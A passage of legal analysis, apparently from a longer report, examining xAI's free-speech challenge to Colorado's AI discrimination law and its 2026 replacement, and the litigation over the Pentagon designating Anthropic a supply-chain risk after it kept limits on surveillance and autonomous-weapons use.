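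Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered any use of AI that resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Discrimination law distinguishes treatment from impact. Rejecting job applicants because they are women is differential treatment. An employer that requires every applicant to lift a very heavy weight may not intend to exclude women, but the rule has a disparate impact because more women than men will fail.

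The law exempted AI that a company offered or used for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could, for example, use AI to find engineering students at women's colleges and invite them to apply.

Developers also had to give businesses that used their systems documents on the risks of discrimination, how they had checked the training data for bias and what they had done about it. They had to publish a summary on their websites and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had caused, or probably caused, discrimination. The businesses had duties of their own. The law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* called the statute the most comprehensive AI law in the country. Only the attorney general could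 enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### Whether xAI would have had to retrain Grok

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims. The most important is that the duty of care would have forced the company to rebuild Grok around Colorado's idea of fairness. xAI relies on *Moody* to argue that training a model is a form of editing, and illustrates the point with basketball. A model might name Denver's Nikola Jokić as the best player because its training text links him most strongly with the sport. A developer from Oklahoma City could train it further until it named Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. xAI says it has made its own choice, which is that Grok should be "maximally truth-seeking", even when the truth is politically incorrect.

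Some of xAI's evidence that rival models reflect their makers' ideology is weak. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini said to walk when asked whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up a car, which xAI attributes to "eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the models failed to account for the need to bring the car.

xAI says meeting the duty would mean changing Grok's training data, architecture or fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed, for instance, pairing "he worked as an engineer" in the training text with "she worked as an engineer". A change like that could affect Grok's answers on every subject, not just hiring. The company also says that its users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers, and that the law is content-based because it covers output about jobs and loans but not about protein folding.

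xAI's complaint also mentions milder methods than retraining, such as changing the system prompt. The duty covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses", so xAI could have adjusted the version it sells to recruiters and left the public chatbot unchanged. The statute also presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met the documentation and reporting requirements. xAI argues, fairly, that a duty to describe its efforts to reduce bias implies a duty to make some, but those efforts need not include retraining.

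### What *303 Creative* protects

Colorado had not answered the complaint when the two sides agreed to pause the case. Its natural defence is that discrimination law regulates decisions and affects speech only incidentally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". The newspaper in *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973) was in a position closer to a software company's. It sorted job advertisements into columns for men and women, and defended the layout as editorial judgement. The Court ruled five to four that the city could forbid the practice, because the columns helped employers to discriminate illegally.

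xAI relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the wedding-website case, which Colorado lost by six votes to three. The designer, Lorie Smith, did not want to make sites for same-sex couples. The ruling did not let her turn people away because they were gay, and she said she would happily design other things for gay clients. Justice Gorsuch also accepted that states can apply such laws to the countless goods and services that express nothing.

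The parties in *303 Creative* had agreed that Smith's websites would be expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what counts as expression. The main dispute in xAI's case would be whether Grok's output is expressive. The company would also have to identify the message that Colorado was forcing it to give, which is easier for some outputs than for others.

### A model that scores job applicants

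Suppose a Denver construction firm buys a model that scores applicants out of 100, and interviews everyone who scores above 70. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, 60 men and 30 women pass. The women's pass rate is half the men's, and since 1978 federal agencies have treated any ratio under four-fifths as a rough sign of disparate impact. The developer finds that the model lowers scores for career gaps. It learned to do this from the firm's past hiring, and the gaps do not predict job performance. Reasonable care would mean removing that factor.

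The firm bought the score to act on it, and the state is not trying to suppress an idea, though the developer could call the score its opinion of each applicant. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred an employer from using diploma and test requirements that excluded black workers at a higher rate and had no proven link to the job. It did not treat the test results as speech. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which xAI cites for a different point, a federal judge in 2024 let a rejected applicant sue a maker of screening software on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

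Even if a court called the score speech, it might give the score less protection than an opinion on a public question. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave less protection to a false credit report sent to five subscribers. *303 Creative* would help the developer little, because the developer has no message about the applicants that it wants to express publicly. Colorado would probably win this case under the *O'Brien* test for laws that restrict speech incidentally.

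### A chatbot that answers a question about hiring

Suppose a manager at the same firm asks Grok whether people with career gaps make worse employees. Grok summarises some research and answers that, on average, they do slightly worse. The manager later rejects a woman who took four years off to raise her children.

Grok's answer is a claim about social science, and the First Amendment would fully protect a magazine that printed it. If courts treat chatbot output as speech, Colorado would have to overcome *303 Creative* and *Chiles* to require a softer answer. The law may not have required one, because its example of a substantial factor was content "concerning a consumer", meaning a particular Colorado resident. But that was only an example, so a cautious developer might still have made Grok vaguer for everyone, including students and journalists who weren't hiring anyone.

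The manager might instead paste in the woman's CV and ask whether to reject her because she may have another child. If Grok answers yes, it is recommending illegal discrimination against a particular person. Colorado could compare this with the job columns in *Pittsburgh Press*. xAI could reply that the newspaper was carrying an employer's illegal offer, whereas Grok was only giving advice, which a friend could lawfully give. Colorado's argument would be much stronger if xAI had sold Grok to the firm to screen applicants, because xAI would then be supplying part of the hiring process.

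### The exemption for diversity

xAI says that the exemption turned the law into "textbook viewpoint discrimination". In its account, Colorado forbade disparities that the state dislikes and allowed those that it favours. The company also says the exemption gave it an unfair choice. It could keep Grok truthful and risk penalties, or build a model to increase diversity and escape them.

The wording was narrower than this suggests. It covered expanding a pool, which normally means finding more people to apply, and did not mention choosing among applicants. Grok is also a general-purpose model, so xAI could hardly claim that Grok's "sole purpose" was to find more applicants.

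The viewpoint claim also depends on whether the output is speech. If the law regulated hiring decisions, the exemption simply left one practice unrestricted, just as a tax law may favour one activity over another. If it regulated speech, xAI's position would be much stronger, because a state that allows output in favour of diversity and penalises comparable output against it is taking a side. The decision in *Chiles* rested on a similar imbalance in another Colorado law. A court could also have removed the exemption and left the rest of the statute in place.

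### The disclosures and the other claims

xAI also argues that the documents and reports were compelled speech that deserved strict scrutiny. In its view, *Zauderer* does not apply because the disclosures advertise nothing and are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. To write them, the company would have to accept Colorado's definition of discrimination, diversity exemption included, and choose among dozens of competing ways to measure bias. xAI says the state could test models itself. It adds that other developers already publish similar research, and mentions a study by Anthropic that found Claude 2 sometimes favoured women and non-white people in simulated decisions.

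Some of the disclosures are more open to this objection than others. Documents for a business using the product are more obviously commercial than the summaries that California's AB 2013 requires, since they describe what the customer has bought. How a developer tested its system is a fact, even if experts would have chosen another test. The report to the attorney general is harder to defend, because a developer would have had to say that its own product had probably caused discrimination. That statement is partly a legal conclusion and close to a confession. The Ninth Circuit objected to similar value judgements in California's climate-risk reports.

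The other four claims do not rest on free speech:

- The law reached beyond Colorado. xAI imagines a clinic in another state using Grok to make a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan.
- It burdened trade between the states far more than it helped Colorado.
- It was too vague. xAI asks whether "historical discrimination" includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century.
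- It violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment by encouraging companies to take race into account.

The argument about other states has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even in other states. The objection that "reasonable care" is vague is weak, because negligence law has used the phrase for generations.

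### The federal case about truthful outputs

On 11 December 2025, four months before xAI sued, President Trump signed an executive order saying that SB 24-205 might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a disparate impact. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when such laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

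The administration fears that the law would force accurate models to give false answers. Suppose the construction firm's job really does need a welding certificate, which 50 of the 100 men and 25 of the 100 women have. An accurate model passes exactly those 75 people, so the women's pass rate is again half the men's. To raise it to four-fifths of the men's rate without failing any qualified men, the model would have to pass 40 women, falsely rating 15 who cannot do the work as qualified.

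But discrimination law does not require this. An employer may use a requirement with a disparate impact if it is job-related and necessary for the business, and Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" impact. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex, so Colorado could not have required that. In the earlier example, removing career gaps made the score a better predictor of who would do the job well. A model trained on past hiring can accurately predict whom managers used to choose but still be wrong about who deserves the job.

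The administration has a better argument about incentives. A developer that faces a $20,000 penalty and is unsure whether a court would accept the certificate as necessary might quietly adjust the scores to be safe. Something similar happened without AI in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated against white firefighters by throwing out a promotion exam because too few black candidates had done well.

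The theory that altered output deceives customers is less convincing, because SB 24-205 would have required developers to tell businesses how they had reduced bias, so buyers would have known about the changes. Congress could override state AI laws, but attempts to do so had failed by spring 2026, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

On 24 April 2026 the administration asked to join xAI's suit. The judge agreed the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case that its attorney general certifies as important. This may be why the government relied on equal protection instead of free speech. Its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, argued that companies would correct every disparity to avoid liability, until "demographic calibration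 becomes the standard for compliance". It also attacked the exemption. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) said the law made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

Colorado could answer that SB 24-205 did not itself classify anyone by race, and that checking whether a product discriminates is different from discriminating. The federal government also places ideological demands on the models it buys, which are harder to reconcile with its objection to Colorado's law.

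### The pause and the replacement law

The same day, the parties asked the court to pause the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung did so on 27 April. His order bars the attorney general from enforcing SB 24-205, or any replacement passed in the same session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. Jenner & Block describes this as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI.

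The legislature then passed a replacement, which had broad support from both parties, and Polis signed it on 14 May (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) drops the requirement that developers take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and its definitions do not mention diversity. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead give businesses documents describing a system's intended uses, the kinds of data behind it, its known limits and how a person should review its output. If the system contributes to a decision against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

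Ordinary discrimination law still applies. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the new act voids contract clauses that shield a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of these systems. For example, a recruiting firm and its software supplier cannot agree that one will cover the cost of the other's discrimination.

The new act also deals with the question about career gaps. It excludes chatbots that answer questions for the public, as long as they are not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The 2024 law had a similar exclusion, but it required a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content, which came much closer to dictating what a developer's model could say. xAI's consumer terms already forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people, but its business terms do not expressly do so. The act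 would therefore probably not cover the public version of Grok, but it would cover a version that xAI sold for hiring.

These changes remove the basis for most of xAI's speech claims. The developers' duties don't require them to alter any answer, and the exemption that xAI could call viewpoint-based is gone. xAI could still object to the compulsory documents, but describing a product's "known limitations" is much closer to factual labelling than reporting on whether it discriminates. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still named the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed.

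xAI had not renewed its challenge by 16 November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record of the case. The docket showed no request for an injunction and no amended complaint. Weiser's office published draft rules in August, which according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026) include detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The act requires final rules by 1 January 2027. If the state meets that deadline, xAI will have until late January at the latest to decide whether the new law is worth fighting.

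## The US government and Anthropic: pressure to change a model's limits

Colorado tried to change models' output by passing a law, but a government can also do so as a customer, by buying only models that meet its conditions. The federal administration, which attacked Colorado's law for distorting truthful answers, sets such conditions itself. In 2026, a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a security risk, and two federal courts disagreed about whether the label punished the company for its speech.

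### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, so its developer may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order also criticises a model, apparently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of Vikings and popes.

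Under guidance the White House budget office issued on 11 December, agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for details such as the system prompt, but under the order they should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

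The neutrality principle would probably fail a free speech challenge if it were a law covering all chatbots. It names only one side's ideas as dogma, so a court could easily find it viewpoint-based. The order itself states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The principle is much easier to defend as a purchasing rule, since an agency that wants software to summarise letters from the public need not buy a chatbot that argues with them.

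### When a buyer's terms become unconstitutional

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) is the leading case on the limits of such conditions. Congress had funded groups that fight HIV/AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy "explicitly opposing prostitution". Some groups worked with sex workers and wanted to stay neutral. The Supreme Court struck down the condition 6–2. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. A pledge of belief does that, because a group cannot hold one opinion while spending federal money and the opposite opinion the rest of the time.

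An agency can therefore require the version of a model that its own staff use to be neutral. It could not require the developer to announce opposition to diversity programmes, and it would have great difficulty defending a term that covered the chatbot the company sells to everyone else. The order contains no such term, but if a developer finds it cheaper to train one model than two, the public will get the federal version. *Open Society* is of little help there, because the company made that choice itself. Developers have less reason to use one model for everyone if they can comply by changing a system prompt.

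A government buyer also may not use its contracts to punish criticism. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish haulier said county officials had ended his contract because he criticised them. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. Judges weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its business, using a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had sacked a teacher for writing to a newspaper.

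### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop it, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

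In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording. Amodei published an essay the same month calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies.

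The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. As Lin later pointed out, the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

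On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". About an hour later, Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and directed the Pentagon to designate it. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

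Formal letters dated 3 March followed. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, a 2010 law to protect military computer systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one before Lin in San Francisco.

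In early rulings, Lin suspended the government's actions in her case on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic could keep its contracts with other agencies but could not sign new defence contracts.

### Retaliation and informal coercion

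To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The rule limits even choices that officials could otherwise make freely. For example, a county may replace its rubbish haulier to save money, but not because the haulier wrote angry letters to the local newspaper.

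Officials can also suppress speech by pressuring a speaker's business partners. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pushed insurers to drop it. She allegedly told Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. It said Vullo could criticise the group and enforce insurance law, but could not threaten its business partners to suppress its advocacy. The Court considered the official's wording and tone, her power over the target, whether the target took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

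By the same test, a White House aide may ask a developer to change its chatbot's answers about the president. The request becomes unconstitutional if he hints that the company's next model will face trouble. Such a hint can be hard to prove when the company depends on official goodwill, as Anthropic did after the model withdrawals in June. Proof was easier in Hegseth's case because he posted his order to contractors on social media.

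### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that what the company had said about its limits was protected speech, including Amodei's public statements and the reasons it gave Hegseth in person. The government argued that contract negotiations involve no speech. Lin answered that negotiations can raise matters of great public importance, and cited *Vullo*, which had rejected a similar attempt to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to expression.

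Her evidence of motive came largely from the government's own statements. In a four-page memorandum justifying the Pentagon's designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, given the company a Top Secret clearance, and recorded no supply-chain concern until the argument became public. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

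Part of this reasoning is open to dispute. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement and carried it out when the deadline passed, as an official would also do if the refusal itself were the reason. But newspapers had covered the dispute for weeks by then, and Amodei had already published his essay. The breadth of the punishment is stronger evidence. A refused contract term might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Trump made civilian agencies stop or why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from private customers.

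That breadth also led Lin to refuse the government the extra leeway that the *Pickering* test would give it as a buyer. She reasoned that a buyer does not forbid other companies to trade with a supplier it has rejected. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

The Pentagon first supported its security claim by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. The company showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that the company planned to, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

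Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander could reasonably worry about relying on software whose supplier might sue over how it was used, but the Pentagon could have addressed that by buying from someone else. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, argues that the case shows the harm officials do with flimsy security claims and hostile posts.

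Lin did not decide whether the government had discriminated by content or viewpoint. She also did not need to decide whether Claude's built-in limits are Anthropic's own speech, as Özden would argue.

### The Washington ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that Claude presented a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

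The majority thought the case was about contract terms. The full title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) contrasts the refused terms with the company's speech. In April, the same three judges had called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On this view, a supplier that refuses the buyer's terms has made a business decision, and the buyer may respond to it.

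Claude's own limits came up only at the hearing in May. Courthouse News reported that Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build its ban on autonomous warfare into the model. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said this was not currently possible. If it had been, the Pentagon would have objected to what the software does rather than to a contract clause, and the judges would have had more reason to ask whether a model's refusals are speech.

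Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Since she would have ruled for Anthropic, she evidently thought the definition did not fit the company. If the court had ruled on that ground, it would not have needed to decide the First Amendment question.

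| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 act |
| What the court thought had provoked the government | Anthropic's statements about its limits | Its refusal of contract terms |
| Claude's built-in limits as speech | Not decided | Not the basis of the ruling |
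| Security risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | "Ample support" for a risk |
| Result | Anthropic won on retaliation | The designation stands |

The courts' rulings differ partly because the statutes differ. The 2010 statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin thought that word poorly described a supplier that argues openly about its contract. The 2018 act refers to "any person". The D.C. Circuit also reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, not the ban covering civilian agencies or the boycott by contractors. But these differences do not explain why the courts disagreed about motive, because the same official made both designations on the same day and Michael's memorandum supported both.

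The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer can influence its next model, and a developer that promises regulators it will fix dangerous behaviour needs that ability. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

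### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments. The company says the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. It also says it received less constitutional due process protection than suspected foreign terrorist groups get. On speech, it says the majority found no evidence of retaliation despite Hegseth's attacks on the company's "ideology", and that this conflicts with Lin's ruling.

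The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A rehearing might not settle the First Amendment dispute, because the full court could decide the case on Henderson's reading of the statute alone.

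Lin's ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude, and the 2018 designation still excludes it from the Pentagon's supply chain. The government appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### A right to keep safeguards and a right to drop them

The protection against retaliation applies whether or not a chatbot's output is speech. It would cover xAI if Colorado punished it for criticising a state law, just as it covered Anthropic in California. It also leaves legislators free to impose the same safety rule on every developer. But it does little for a company that keeps a safeguard without speaking about it, because the company has to show that officials were reacting to its speech.

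A stronger right would protect the safeguards themselves. Suppose Hegseth had carried out his other threat and used the Defense Production Act. If he had ordered Anthropic to deliver the existing model and ignored the two contract clauses, he would have compelled a sale, which raises no obvious speech problem. If he had ordered the company to retrain Claude to stop refusing some request, Anthropic could have cited *303 Creative* and argued that the state was making it express values it rejects. That argument would be better for a model that writes reports than for one that steers a drone, because a flight path expresses very little. A speech right may therefore help Anthropic least with the military uses that worry it most.

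A developer that wanted fewer safeguards would have the same right. If a court protected Anthropic's decision that Claude should refuse a request, it could not deny protection to xAI's decision that Grok should answer it merely because the judges preferred caution. xAI made this argument against Colorado, and a developer could make it against a duty to refuse requests for weapons instructions.

The two companies would still not have the same chance of winning. Even under strict scrutiny, a state might be able to defend a narrow duty to refuse help with biological weapons, because a single careless developer could cause mass deaths. A government that wants a safeguard removed could usually buy a different model, which would be a less restrictive alternative. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal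 with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Both facts would have weakened any claim that he needed to override Claude's limits. A right for developers also cannot keep AI out of mass surveillance or autonomous weapons while another company is willing to supply it. Congress could do that by limiting what the Pentagon may do.
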